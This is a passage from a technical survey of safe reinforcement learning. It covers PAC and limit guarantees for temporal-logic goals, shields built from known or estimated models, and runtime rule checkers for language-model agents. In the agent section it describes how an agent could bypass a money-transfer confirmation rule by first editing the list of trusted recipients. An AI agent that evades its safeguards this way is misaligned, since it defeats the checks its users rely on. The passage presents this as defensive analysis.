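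In the two-button machine with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000, because it takes about that many presses of the slippery button to reach *bad* with 95 percent probability. As p approaches zero, T grows without limit. So a designer who supplies T for this machine is promising that the slip probability is either zero or at least about 3/T.

The ω-PAC algorithm takes as inputs T, the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ. It builds a model of the environment in which a state-action pair counts as known after k visits. Until then, the pair leads in the model to an imaginary state where the requirement is satisfied forever. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps from the initial state and updates the model. It stops when the policy can only reach known pairs within T steps. The imaginary state steers the learner toward actions whose consequences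 are still unknown, so the method is unsuitable for staying safe during learning.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the optimum. The proof adds up three kinds of error:

- In the true environment, a run fails to settle within T steps with probability at most ε.
- The number k is large enough to estimate each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states. Over |S| possible successors and T steps, these errors add up to at most ε.
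- A run in the model therefore fails to settle within T steps with probability at most 2ε. Together with the estimation error, this means that a policy's satisfaction probability differs by at most 3ε between the model and the true environment.

The truly optimal policy thus loses at most 3ε in the model. The policy the algorithm chooses is at least as good in the model, and loses at most another 3ε in the true environment.

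The formula for k is

k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²)

where |A| is the number of actions. Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with 12 combined states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19, using ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the formula requires about 71 million visits to each of the 48 pairs, and the guarantee is only that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum. The computation took about 40 minutes, and every run they observed produced an optimal policy, so far fewer visits would probably have been enough. (The proof also has a small gap. It applies the union bound to pairs of states and actions but not to their successors. Adding a factor of |S| inside the logarithm repairs this and raises k by about a third in this example.)

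A designer who knows p_min but not T can use a lemma from the same paper:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

The lemma allows for the worst case, in which a run has to pass through all the states in one particular order and every step has probability p_min. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, each attempt succeeds with probability 10^−10, and the bound on T is about 6 × 10^11 steps. At a thousand steps per second, a run of this length would last 19 years. If the environment has two actions and δ is 0.1, the formula for k gives about 10^28 visits per pair with this T.

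If the learner can query any state directly, finding the complete graph of the same environment with 90 percent confidence takes only 73 visits per pair, or 1,460 samples in total. Much of the difference comes from the weaker access and the worst-case bound, but the goals also differ, because the graph is enough only if a perfectly safe policy exists. A designer can make the learning task much easier by building the environment so that such a policy exists, for instance by adding a state in which the machine is permanently switched off.

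### The data cannot confirm the assumption

All of these results require somebody to supply p_min, T or the graph. The learner can't estimate p_min from the same data, for instance by taking the smallest observed frequency, because a transition that would lower p_min may be too rare to show up in the sample, as in the impossibility proofs. Data can show that a proposed p_min is too high, because a transition may turn out to be rarer than the designer claimed, but they can't confirm that it is low enough.

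If the assumed p_min is too high, the learner can become confident that an unsafe button is safe. Suppose the two-button machine has a true slip probability of one in 100,000, but its designer believes that p_min is 0.01. The learner presses each button 688 times, and the probability that it sees no slip is more than 99 percent. If it sees none, it concludes, at a nominal confidence of 0.999 for each button, that both are safe forever. If it then settles on the slippery one, the machine has a 50 percent chance of entering *bad* within about 69,000 steps.

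The interval of Ashok and colleagues has the same weakness. A user can tell from an interval of width 1 that the data were insufficient, but if p_min is wrong, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value. Recurrence time is no easier to check, since a run that has stayed in harmless states for a million steps looks settled whether or not an exit exists.

A cautious designer can choose a very low value, such as one in a billion, but ruling out one successor at δ = 0.001 then takes about 6.9 billion visits. A learner could also keep lowering its guess, but no amount of data would confirm that the guess was low enough.

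### States, labels and dynamics that stay the same

Three further assumptions receive less attention. One is that there are finitely many states and that they capture everything that affects what happens next. Suppose a robot's state records its position but not whether the floor is wet. A thousand successful crossings on dry days are then little evidence about the first wet one, because the samples don't come from a single fixed distribution. A more detailed state description helps, but it tends to lower p_min. If ten independent components each fail with probability 0.01 per step, the transition in which all ten fail at once has probability 10^−20. A continuous space may have no positive p_min, so methods for such systems often assume some form of regularity, such as Lipschitz continuity.

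The labels also have to be correct. If a bad state is labelled *ok*, a learner with a perfect graph may include it in the safe set and enter it repeatedly. More samples don't help, because each visit returns the same wrong label. Yang and colleagues describe the labelling as a classifier that maps states to truth values. If that classifier is itself a trained model, its errors add to the failure probability δ by an amount these theorems don't bound.

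Finally, the dynamics must not change. Suppose a button never slips when new but slips one time in a hundred once 100,000 presses have worn it out. Then 688 presses without a slip at the start are no evidence about the worn button. The designer can include wear in the state, but each level of wear occurs only once in a machine's lifetime, so collecting 688 samples of one level takes 688 machines.

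An opponent can cause a similar problem deliberately. For two-player systems, Ashok and colleagues assume that the learner controls the opponent during sampling or that the opponent plays fairly. They note that the opponent could otherwise avoid its best strategy until the sampling is over. Anyone testing a system that attackers will later probe has to deal with this possibility.

### Where a bound on p_min could come from

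The literature offers few examples of environments where p_min is known. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* gives two. In chemical reaction systems, researchers typically know bounds on the reaction rates. And when a system is written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic models, a reader can find the smallest probability in the program text without constructing all the states. In the PRISM case, though, the environment isn't really unknown, because the program already describes it. Sampling saves the work of analysing a very large model, and the result applies to a physical system only to the extent that the model describes that system accurately.

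Randomized protocols and games of chance are similar cases. If all the randomness comes from coin tosses or dice the designer included, the rules determine p_min. This bound applies only to the protocol, because the hardware running it can fail in ways the rules don't cover. Engineers can sometimes justify part of the graph directly, for example when a mechanical stop prevents an arm from reaching a certain position, though this assumes the stop doesn't break.

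Most safety engineering puts an upper limit on the probability of failure, for example by showing that a valve fails less than once in a billion operations. The theorems require a lower limit on the probability of any failure that is possible, so that the valve either never fails or fails at least at some fixed rate. Better engineering makes this harder to justify, because it usually makes frequent failures rare without making them impossible. For a software agent that deals with people and with programs on the open internet, nobody can list the states, and there is no obvious physical or engineering argument that every possible event has at least some fixed probability.

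## Learners that become safe eventually but cannot say when

A learner that keeps lowering its guess at p_min will eventually get below the true value, even though no data can confirm that it has. From then on, the assumption behind its calculations is true, and it can converge to an optimal policy even for requirements that allow no PAC guarantee.

Unlike a PAC guarantee, convergence in the limit allows the number of samples needed to vary between environments and between runs. Suppose a learner on the two-button machine keeps pressing left, with a reset after each slip. It recommends left until it observes a slip, then recommends right ever after. If left is the slippery button, the first slip takes 1/p presses on average and eventually happens with probability 1. If right is the slippery button, the recommendation is correct from the start. The learner therefore makes only finitely many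 wrong recommendations, whatever p is. But after a million presses without a slip, nobody can tell whether left is safe or the slip is still to come.

### Halving the guess at every stage

Palasamudram and colleagues build an algorithm on this idea for requirements of the form F goal. At stage k, it sets the guessed p_min, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ to 1/2^k. It then simulates runs, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the goal, and outputs the policy that looks best. Ashok and colleagues compute the bounds in much the same way, but with a known p_min.

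The proof has three steps. First, 1/2^k eventually falls below the true p_min. From then on, given enough simulated runs, each stage has a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, its policy is within 1/2^k of the optimum. Second, the algorithm only considers policies that choose one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a positive gap between the optimum and the best suboptimal policy. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any policy within 1/2^k of the optimum must be optimal. Third, the failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every stage after some finite one outputs an optimal policy.

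Let K_opt be the first stage at which 1/2^k is below both p_min and the gap. In the three-state machine, where the two fixed policies have satisfaction probabilities 1 and 0, K_opt depends only on p. It is 10 if p is 0.001, 20 if p is one in a million and 30 if p is one in a billion. Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a general lower bound on the gap from the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. For the three-state machine with p = 0.001, this bound is about 4 × 10^−42, which would put K_opt at 138 instead of 10. An observer would also need to know the denominators to use the bound.

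The paper slightly overstates the case when it describes K_opt as the stage beyond which only optimal policies appear. Each later stage can still fail, so the last bad stage is random. But for any K that is at least K_opt, the probability that at least one stage after K fails is at most 1/2^K. Someone who knew K_opt could therefore stop a few stages later with very little risk.

The same approach extends to G ¬bad. The highest probability of satisfying this property equals the highest probability of reaching the largest safe set before any bad state. The learner has to compute this set from its estimated transition graph, but it gets the graph wrong only finitely often, for the same reason as before.

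The guarantee applies only to the policies that the algorithm outputs. To collect data, the algorithm also takes a random action with some fixed probability μ at every step. If μ is 0.01, it presses the slippery button of the two-button machine at least once every 200 steps on average. With p = 0.001, it slips about once every 200,000 steps, and this continues indefinitely, even after all the policies it outputs have become perfect.

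### Convergence that only the experimenters could see

Palasamudram and colleagues call the number of simulated runs their proof requires "astronomically large". In the three-state machine with p = 0.001, the number of samples per transition that the formula requires at stage 10 has about 50,000 digits. The code uses far fewer runs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The code ran ten times on each of nine standard test models. It settled on an optimal or nearly optimal policy at stage 2 in the median model and at stage 7 in the slowest. The number of samples ranged from 55, for a model with 7 states, to 569 million, for one with 1,038 states. In one of the nine models, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0, so every policy is optimal and the model doesn't test whether the code can find one.

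The theorem doesn't explain such early success, since at stage 2 the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/4 and tolerates an error of 1/4. The experimenters recognized the success because they already knew the optimal values. In a model of philosophers competing for forks, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the algorithm's bounds only began to tighten around stage 16. A user working in an unknown environment would have had only those bounds for judging the policy.

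The code stops by itself once the gap between its bounds no longer shrinks by more than a set amount. In the three-state machine with a tiny p, this can happen far too early, before the learner has any evidence about which button is good. After enough presses without an exit, the algorithm treats the machine as unable to leave *start* and sets both bounds on reaching *haven* to 0, so the gap between them stays at zero. The code also enforces a minimum number of stages, but the number needed depends on p.

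### What may still go wrong infinitely often

Le, Wagner and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) had already shown that learning in the limit is possible for every LTL formula. They translate the formula into rewards and maximize the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For G ¬bad, the learner could receive a reward of 1 at each step until the run enters a bad state, and 0 from then on. A run's long-run average is then 1 if it never enters a bad state and 0 if it does, even if it first does so at step one million. A policy's expected average reward therefore equals the probability that it satisfies the formula.

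In general, the rewards have to depend on what happened earlier in the run. One example in the paper is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depended only on the current transition, a car that never visited the station would earn the same long-run average as one that visited it once. A small automaton, called a reward machine, solves this by counting the visits.

The learner then solves a series of discounted problems, moving the discount factor γ ever closer to 1. In the two-button machine, the buttons' discounted rewards differ clearly only when 1/(1 − γ) is roughly 1/p or larger. The learner doesn't know p, so it has to keep raising γ.

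Le and colleagues prove that the values of the learned policies approach the optimum. This alone allows every policy to fall short, for example by 1/k at stage k, which is why Palasamudram and colleagues present their own result as stronger. The difference disappears if the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, because values from a finite set can approach the optimum only by eventually reaching it.

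A regret guarantee permits more. Regret is the total amount by which the policies used so far have fallen short of the optimum. If a learner has used policies with satisfaction probabilities v_1 to v_K over K runs, and the optimum is v*, its regret is

R(K) = (v* − v_1) + (v* − v_2) + … + (v* − v_K)

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret over K runs grows roughly like the square root of K, so the average regret per run tends to zero. A learner whose regret grows this slowly can still keep returning to a bad policy forever. Suppose that v* is 1 and a learner uses a policy with satisfaction probability 0 in runs 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a perfect policy in all the others. After a million runs, it has used the bad policy 1,000 times, and its average regret is only 0.001.

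Majumdar and colleagues do offer a stopping rule, which lets the user stop once the bound on average regret is small enough. They can offer it because the user supplies p_min. The bound covers only the average regret of the policies used so far, so the latest policy may still be poor.

These two algorithms also return to the initial state after a bad run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a learner that never resets, but only for requirements that no finite beginning of a run can violate. This excludes G ¬bad but allows F G ¬bad, which requires that the run eventually stop entering bad states, however often it did so before. The paper's main setting also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

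### Finding every unsafe action in finite expected time

A learner can also limit the harm it does while collecting data if it receives a signal whenever an action causes damage. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. The simplest version has several actions and no states. The learner keeps trying the actions and permanently drops any that causes damage. It never drops a safe action, and with probability 1 it eventually drops every unsafe one. If an action causes damage with probability μ_a, the learner tries it 1/μ_a times on average before dropping it.

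In an MDP, the learner also drops an action if it observes a transition to a state where no actions are left. This is the procedure for finding the largest safe set, carried out with samples instead of a known graph. The expected number of samples until the learner has found every unsafe state-action pair is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| · ln(|S||A| + 1) / ρ

Here, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay, in steps, before the damage from an unsafe action can show. The learner doesn't need to know ρ or L, but the theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, that the damage signal is always right, that the learner can query any state and action, and that it can continue after damage.

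This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because ρ is in the denominator of the bound. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a delay of 5 steps, the bound is about 550 million samples if ρ is one in a thousand, and 550 trillion if ρ is one in a billion. The expected time is finite in every environment, but no single finite bound holds for all of them.

Castellano and colleagues argue that finding the unsafe actions takes far fewer samples than learning a nearly optimal policy for discounted rewards. This depends on ρ, which appears in their bound but not in the one they compare it with. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their bound has a factor of (L + 1)/ρ where the other has 10^8. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is therefore larger if ρ is below about 10^-8.

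The amount of damage has a much better bound. The learner drops a state-action pair as soon as it causes damage, so each pair can cause damage at most once. In the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, that means at most 10,000 damaging events whatever the transition probabilities, so rarer hazards delay the damage without adding to it.

The learner still can't tell when it has found the last unsafe action unless it knows how many there are. In the two-button machine, it knows that exactly one button is slippery, so it can stop after the first slip. If it were possible that neither button was slippery, it would have no reason to stop at any particular point.

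A stopping rule becomes possible if the designer tolerates some damage. Suppose a damage rate of up to 0.01 per try is acceptable. The learner then compares how probable an action's record is at a rate of 0.01 and at a rate of 0.005, and drops the action once the record is 20 times as probable at the higher rate. The probability that it drops an action whose true rate is 0.005 or less is at most 0.05. If the true rate is above 0.01, it drops the action after at most about 1,900 tries on average. (The paper's formula gives about 1,540 because it ignores how far the final observation can carry the test past its threshold.) The number of tries depends only on values the designer has chosen, so the designer can calculate in advance how many are enough for a given confidence. But an action that passes may still have a damage rate of 0.01, and repeating such an action forever is certain to violate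 G ¬bad.

### Releasing a policy before the limit

A developer who releases a fixed policy stops the learning at some stage, and a theorem about the limit doesn't show whether the policy from that stage is any good. Stage 20 of the staged algorithm, run with as many samples as the proof requires, has a guarantee for environments in which p_min is at least about one in a million. But a developer who relies on this guarantee assumes a value for p_min, as in the PAC results.

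The theorems give a better reason to continue learning after release. Under their assumptions about the environment, the errors eventually stop if the developer keeps collecting data and updating the policy, and if the learner can observe its failures and recover from them. Random exploration in the real environment would keep causing damage, so it would have to happen in a simulator, where it can reveal only the hazards that the simulator reproduces.

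The rule of dropping an action after it first causes damage is easier to apply to a released system. Suppose a manufacturer has a million identical machines in use and can immediately block an action on all of them. If monitoring detects every damaging event and no two happen at almost the same time, each unsafe state-action pair causes damage once across the whole fleet rather than once per machine. If even one such event is unacceptable, someone has to rule out the unsafe actions before any machine tries them, which requires a model of the environment.

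## Shields computed from a known model

A shield is a component between an agent and its environment. It blocks or replaces any action that, according to a model, might leave the agent unable to avoid a bad state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea from formal verification to reinforcement learning. In that paper, the designer computes the shield before learning starts, from the safety requirement and a model of what can happen in the environment, so the shield needs no samples.

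### A robot on a loading platform

Suppose a robot drives on a loading platform that ends in a pit. It has two actions, forward and back, and on sloping ground it sometimes slides downhill even when it reverses. The table lists every next state with positive probability.

| State | Forward may lead to | Back may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| dock | aisle | dock |
| aisle | ramp | dock |
| ramp | edge | aisle or edge |
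| edge | pit | ramp or pit |
| pit (bad) | pit | pit |

Finding the largest safe set, by repeatedly deleting the states where every action may lead outside it, takes three rounds here:

- At the start, the set contains dock, aisle, ramp and edge.
- In round 1, edge drops out, because both of its actions may end in the pit.
- In round 2, ramp drops out. Neither of its actions can reach the pit directly, but both may lead to edge.
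- In round 3, nothing changes. The robot can reverse from the aisle to the dock, and both actions are harmless in the dock.

The safe set is therefore the dock and the aisle. The shield permits both actions in the dock but only "back" in the aisle. A filter that looked just one step ahead would let the robot drive onto the ramp, since the ramp itself is not a bad state. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the computation always ends.

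The guarantee holds for runs of any length, by induction. The robot starts in the safe set, and every action the shield permits keeps it there, whichever possible next state occurs. So if the robot is in the set after n steps, it is also there after n + 1 steps. The designer only has to check the permitted actions in each of the finitely many states in the set.

Since the safe set depends only on the transition graph, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst of the possible next states. They also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, it would lead to a violation with positive probability whatever the learner did afterwards.

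### Filtering actions during learning and use

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can come before the agent and provide a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can come after the agent and replace a forbidden choice. Either way, the agent can explore at random from the first step without entering a bad state, if the model is correct.

A shield that replaces actions doesn't depend on how the agent works, so a designer can add it to a finished policy. But suppose that during training the robot in the aisle keeps choosing "forward", the shield executes "back", and the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to "forward". The agent then has no reason to stop choosing "forward". Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for such choices, but even then the final policy may contain unsafe actions. Safety comes from the combination of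 policy and shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

A shield's choice of replacement action affects the reward. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) says that existing shields commonly pick a random safe action or use a fixed fallback controller, without accounting for the effect on later rewards. The paper's shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead, which could be enough to find the best path in small grid worlds.

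The model can contain very little, as in the 2017 paper's example of a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second and, while the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. After each switch, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds. This valve rule is not an invariance property of the water level, but it becomes one when the state also records how long ago the valve last moved.

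The algorithm uses only these ranges to compute that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add 6 litres. The learner's task was to save energy, but the shield doesn't depend on the relation between water level and energy use, which the designer didn't know. Computing the shield took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings and reported the results mostly as reward curves, without a table of violations:

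- In two grid worlds, a robot had to avoid walls, bombs and a moving opponent. Only the unshielded learners ever had negative rewards.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. There were no violations with the shield, and the game score was about the same as without it.
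- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shields thus did not reduce reward in these tests, and they often sped up learning. This is plausible when unsafe behaviour also earns little reward, as in the grid worlds and the car task, where crashes carried a penalty. But if the packages lay on the ramp, the shield would keep the robot on the platform from ever doing its job, no matter how unlikely a slide was.

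### Allowing a little risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a shield for environments where perfect safety is impossible or too restrictive. It needs the transition probabilities as well as the graph. For every action, the designer computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield then compares this risk with that of the safest available action and permits the action if

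δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues compute these risks over the next ten steps only. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so all actions would look equally bad. Errors in the model also add up as the horizon grows. In their main test, the game Pac-Man, the model included the behaviour of the ghosts that hunt the player. They had estimated this behaviour by watching ghosts in small mazes.

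Each game of Pac-Man ended when the player either collected all the dots or met a ghost, so the share of games the player lost is the share with a violation. The table covers 300 training games for each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Caught, no shield | Caught, with shield | Score, no shield | Score, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
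| 17 × 10 | 3 | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

In the smallest maze, the shield cut the number of captures from about 288 to about 48. In the largest, it raised the score by almost 470 points but prevented hardly any captures. The player survived longer and collected more dots, until the ghosts surrounded it in a way that nobody could foresee ten steps ahead. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, a shield covering the eight crossings nearest the exit cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 84 to 29 percent and raised the average score from −186 to 420.

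Small ten-step risks can also add up. Suppose that reversing on the ramp makes the robot slide to the edge once in 1,000 attempts, and that reversing at the edge ends in the pit once in 100. A robot that always reverses as soon as it reaches the ramp falls about once in 100,000 trips. A shield that tolerates an added risk of 0.001 would approve every trip, yet over 100,000 trips the robot has a 63 percent chance of falling into the pit at least once.

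### Why a shield cannot see the whole risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the shields of Jansen and colleagues do not guarantee any particular level of safety, even if the model is exact. In one example, an agent faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1 and can first take two optional gambles, each with a risk of 0.1. Either gamble alone raises the total risk to 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits both, because it evaluates each one separately and 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that takes both gambles reaches the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds a limit of 0.2.

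The difficulty isn't specific to this formula. For example, an agent might reach a fork where chance sends it left or right with equal probability. On each side, one of two actions leads to the bad state. The designer permits a total risk of 0.5. An agent that would take the bad action on only one side, whether left or right, stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it on both sides is certain to reach the bad state.

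When the agent arrives on the left and chooses the bad action, the shield must block or allow it without information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If it allows the action on both sides, the risk exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues use such an example to prove that, for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both guarantees the risk stays within the limit and never interferes with an acceptable agent. Shields for perfect safety achieve both.

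Their own solution grants permissions in the order the agent asks for them. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices it blocked, one at a time, as long as the worst agent it would then allow stays within the limit. It has to wait until the episode is over because, at the fork, a shield that updated mid-run would permit the bad action on the left in runs that go left and the one on the right in runs that go right, so the total risk would be 1.

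The table compares three shields on four tasks, using agents that had learned to pursue reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, after the slash, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "fixed tolerance" column shows a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that limits how much risk each action may add.

| Task | Permitted risk | No shield | Perfect safety | Fixed tolerance | Updated after each episode |
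|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |

With a fixed tolerance, the shield often behaved like either the strictest shield or no shield at all. In the corridor, requiring perfect safety left the agent only 2 percent of its choices. These figures measure freedom rather than reward, but an agent this restricted is effectively no longer following its own policy. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP, including all its probabilities.

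### Shields from estimated probabilities

Designers rarely know the probabilities exactly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples and compute an interval for each one, so that with, say, 95 percent confidence, every interval contains the true value. The shield then assumes the worst values within the intervals.

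Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also handle the fork problem by giving the agent a budget of permitted risk. With each action, the agent must declare how it will divide this budget among the possible next states. At the fork, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign a risk of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. On the right, the shield then allows only the safe action. Because the agent commits in advance, they can prove that their shield is safe and still allows every policy that meets the limit under the worst-case probabilities. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns shields that use only the actions an agent has chosen so far.

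Tests on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man compared the cautious shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact. The second shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when it had few or moderately many samples. The cautious shield met the required level throughout, but it reduced reward when samples were few, and in one Pac-Man variant the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With up to 20,000 samples per state and action, the results came close to those obtained with the true probabilities. Each safety figure comes from only 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even if none of those episodes contained a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 6 percent, so the proof is stronger evidence for the cautious shield than these tests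 are.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their samples from a simulator before the shield exists. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead recompute the shield while the agent learns in the environment where it has to be safe. Suppose that, from the data so far, an action's probability of leading to an unsafe state could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield blocks the action, but then the agent never collects the data that might show the risk to be only 10 percent. An optimistic shield permits the action, even though its risk may exceed the limit.

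The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore reach a state where no action meets the limit. In such a state, the shield allows the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

For systems with continuous states, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a precomputed backup policy with a learned statistical model that attaches error margins to its predictions. Whether the backup policy takes over in time depends on how accurate the error margins are.

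Methods that estimate the transition probabilities still need outside knowledge of which transitions exist. Brorholt and colleagues assume a known transition graph, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either the graph or p_min.

### One missing transition

Suppose the designer of the platform robot has never seen it slide while reversing on the ramp and leaves that transition out of the model. The table then lists the aisle as the only outcome of "back" on the ramp.

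The computation now deletes edge in round 1 and stops, because the ramp seems to have a safe way out. The safe set becomes dock, aisle and ramp, and the shield permits trips onto the ramp as long as the robot reverses afterwards. The induction argument is still valid for the model, but in the real environment the robot slides to the edge once in 1,000 trips, and from there no action is certain to avoid the pit. If the robot keeps visiting the ramp, it will eventually fall with probability 1, so one wrong entry in the table has reduced the satisfaction probability from the calculated 1 to 0.

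The shield's behavior after the slide depends on how it was built. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any event that contradicts the model as a win for the shield. After such an event, their shield permits every action, including driving forward into the pit. The risk per trip then lies between one in 100,000, if the robot happens to reverse at the edge, and one in 1,000, if it drives on. A designer could instead let the event trigger an alarm or an emergency stop, because it proves that the model is wrong, but this helps only if the robot can still stop safely by then.

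If the designer includes a transition that never occurs, the safe set may shrink, but it remains safe. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a conservative model, which must allow everything that the real environment can do and may allow more. A designer who is unsure about a transition should include it. But if the model allows every state to follow every action, the safe set is empty and the shield permits no actions, so a useful shield requires someone to claim that certain transitions can't happen.

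Testing can't fully support that claim, just as no number of presses could show the learner in the two-button machine that a button never slips. The shield moves this problem from the learner to whoever writes the model. That person may know something that samples can't show, such as the maximum flow through a pipe, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that knowledge.

### Rules for language-model agents

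A language-model agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example to run code, send emails or move money. Nobody has a transition graph for such an agent's environment, but several systems check its actions while it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing these checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to test, and a response. For instance, a rule can require the user's confirmation when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

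The conditions concern what the program can observe at that moment. Wang and colleagues' examples include whether a command is destructive, whether an object a robot is about to throw is fragile, and whether an obstacle is within a certain distance of a car. The checks take milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules in three areas. The rules stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe executions on a benchmark of risky programming tasks with 25 types of vulnerability. They also prevented all hazardous actions by simulated household robots in ten categories of tasks, and every violation of traffic law in the tested driving scenarios.

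Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. For the household robots, 96 percent of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the hazardous actions. They detected 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. All these results measure how well the rules covered particular sets of tests. They don't give a hazard rate for an agent in use, where the mix of tasks is different and the agent may reach hazards by routes that no test included.

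*ShieldAgent* (2025) instead uses a language model to check the conditions. It groups safety rules by the kind of action they apply to, and the model then plans how to use various tools to check whether each condition is true. Rules can therefore include conditions that a simple program can't test, such as whether a message reveals private information. But a rule then works only if the model judges its conditions correctly, which corresponds to the problem of wrong labels in an MDP.

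Neither kind of rule comes with a safe set. *AgentSpec* formally describes an agent by its states, actions, observations and policy, but includes no function that gives the possible results of an action. A checker can therefore evaluate the history so far and the next action, but it can't work backwards from a bad state to find the point where that state becomes unavoidable. Whoever writes a rule has to work that out. For example, a rule that makes a car brake when an obstacle is 20 metres away is adequate only if the car can stop within that distance.

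That calculation is feasible for a driving rule, but when an agent has a command line, the effect of an action may depend on files, programs and remote machines that the rule's author has never seen. Under the rule about money transfers, for example, an agent could first add a stranger to the list of family members, which no rule forbids, and then send the stranger money without triggering a request for confirmation. A backward computation would find this route only if its model records that editing the list changes which transfers need confirmation.

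Alshiekh and colleagues remark that a model is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. A rule that refers only to the action itself doesn't need one. For example, "The agent never makes a transfer without the user's confirmation" is an invariance property that a checker can enforce forever if every transfer has to pass through it. "The agent's money never reaches a fraudster" also depends on who the recipient is and whether the user notices, so checking the agent's actions alone can't guarantee it.

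## Cautious exploration: staying safe while learning

Without a model of the environment, a designer can't compute a shield, and the learner has to find out from experience which actions are dangerous. In a simulator, it can cause damage, reset and try again. But a real helicopter can't be reset after a crash, so the learner discovers the danger too late to use what it has learned.

Most exploration algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so every mistake can eventually be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before these algorithms had explored much.

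### One press is one too many

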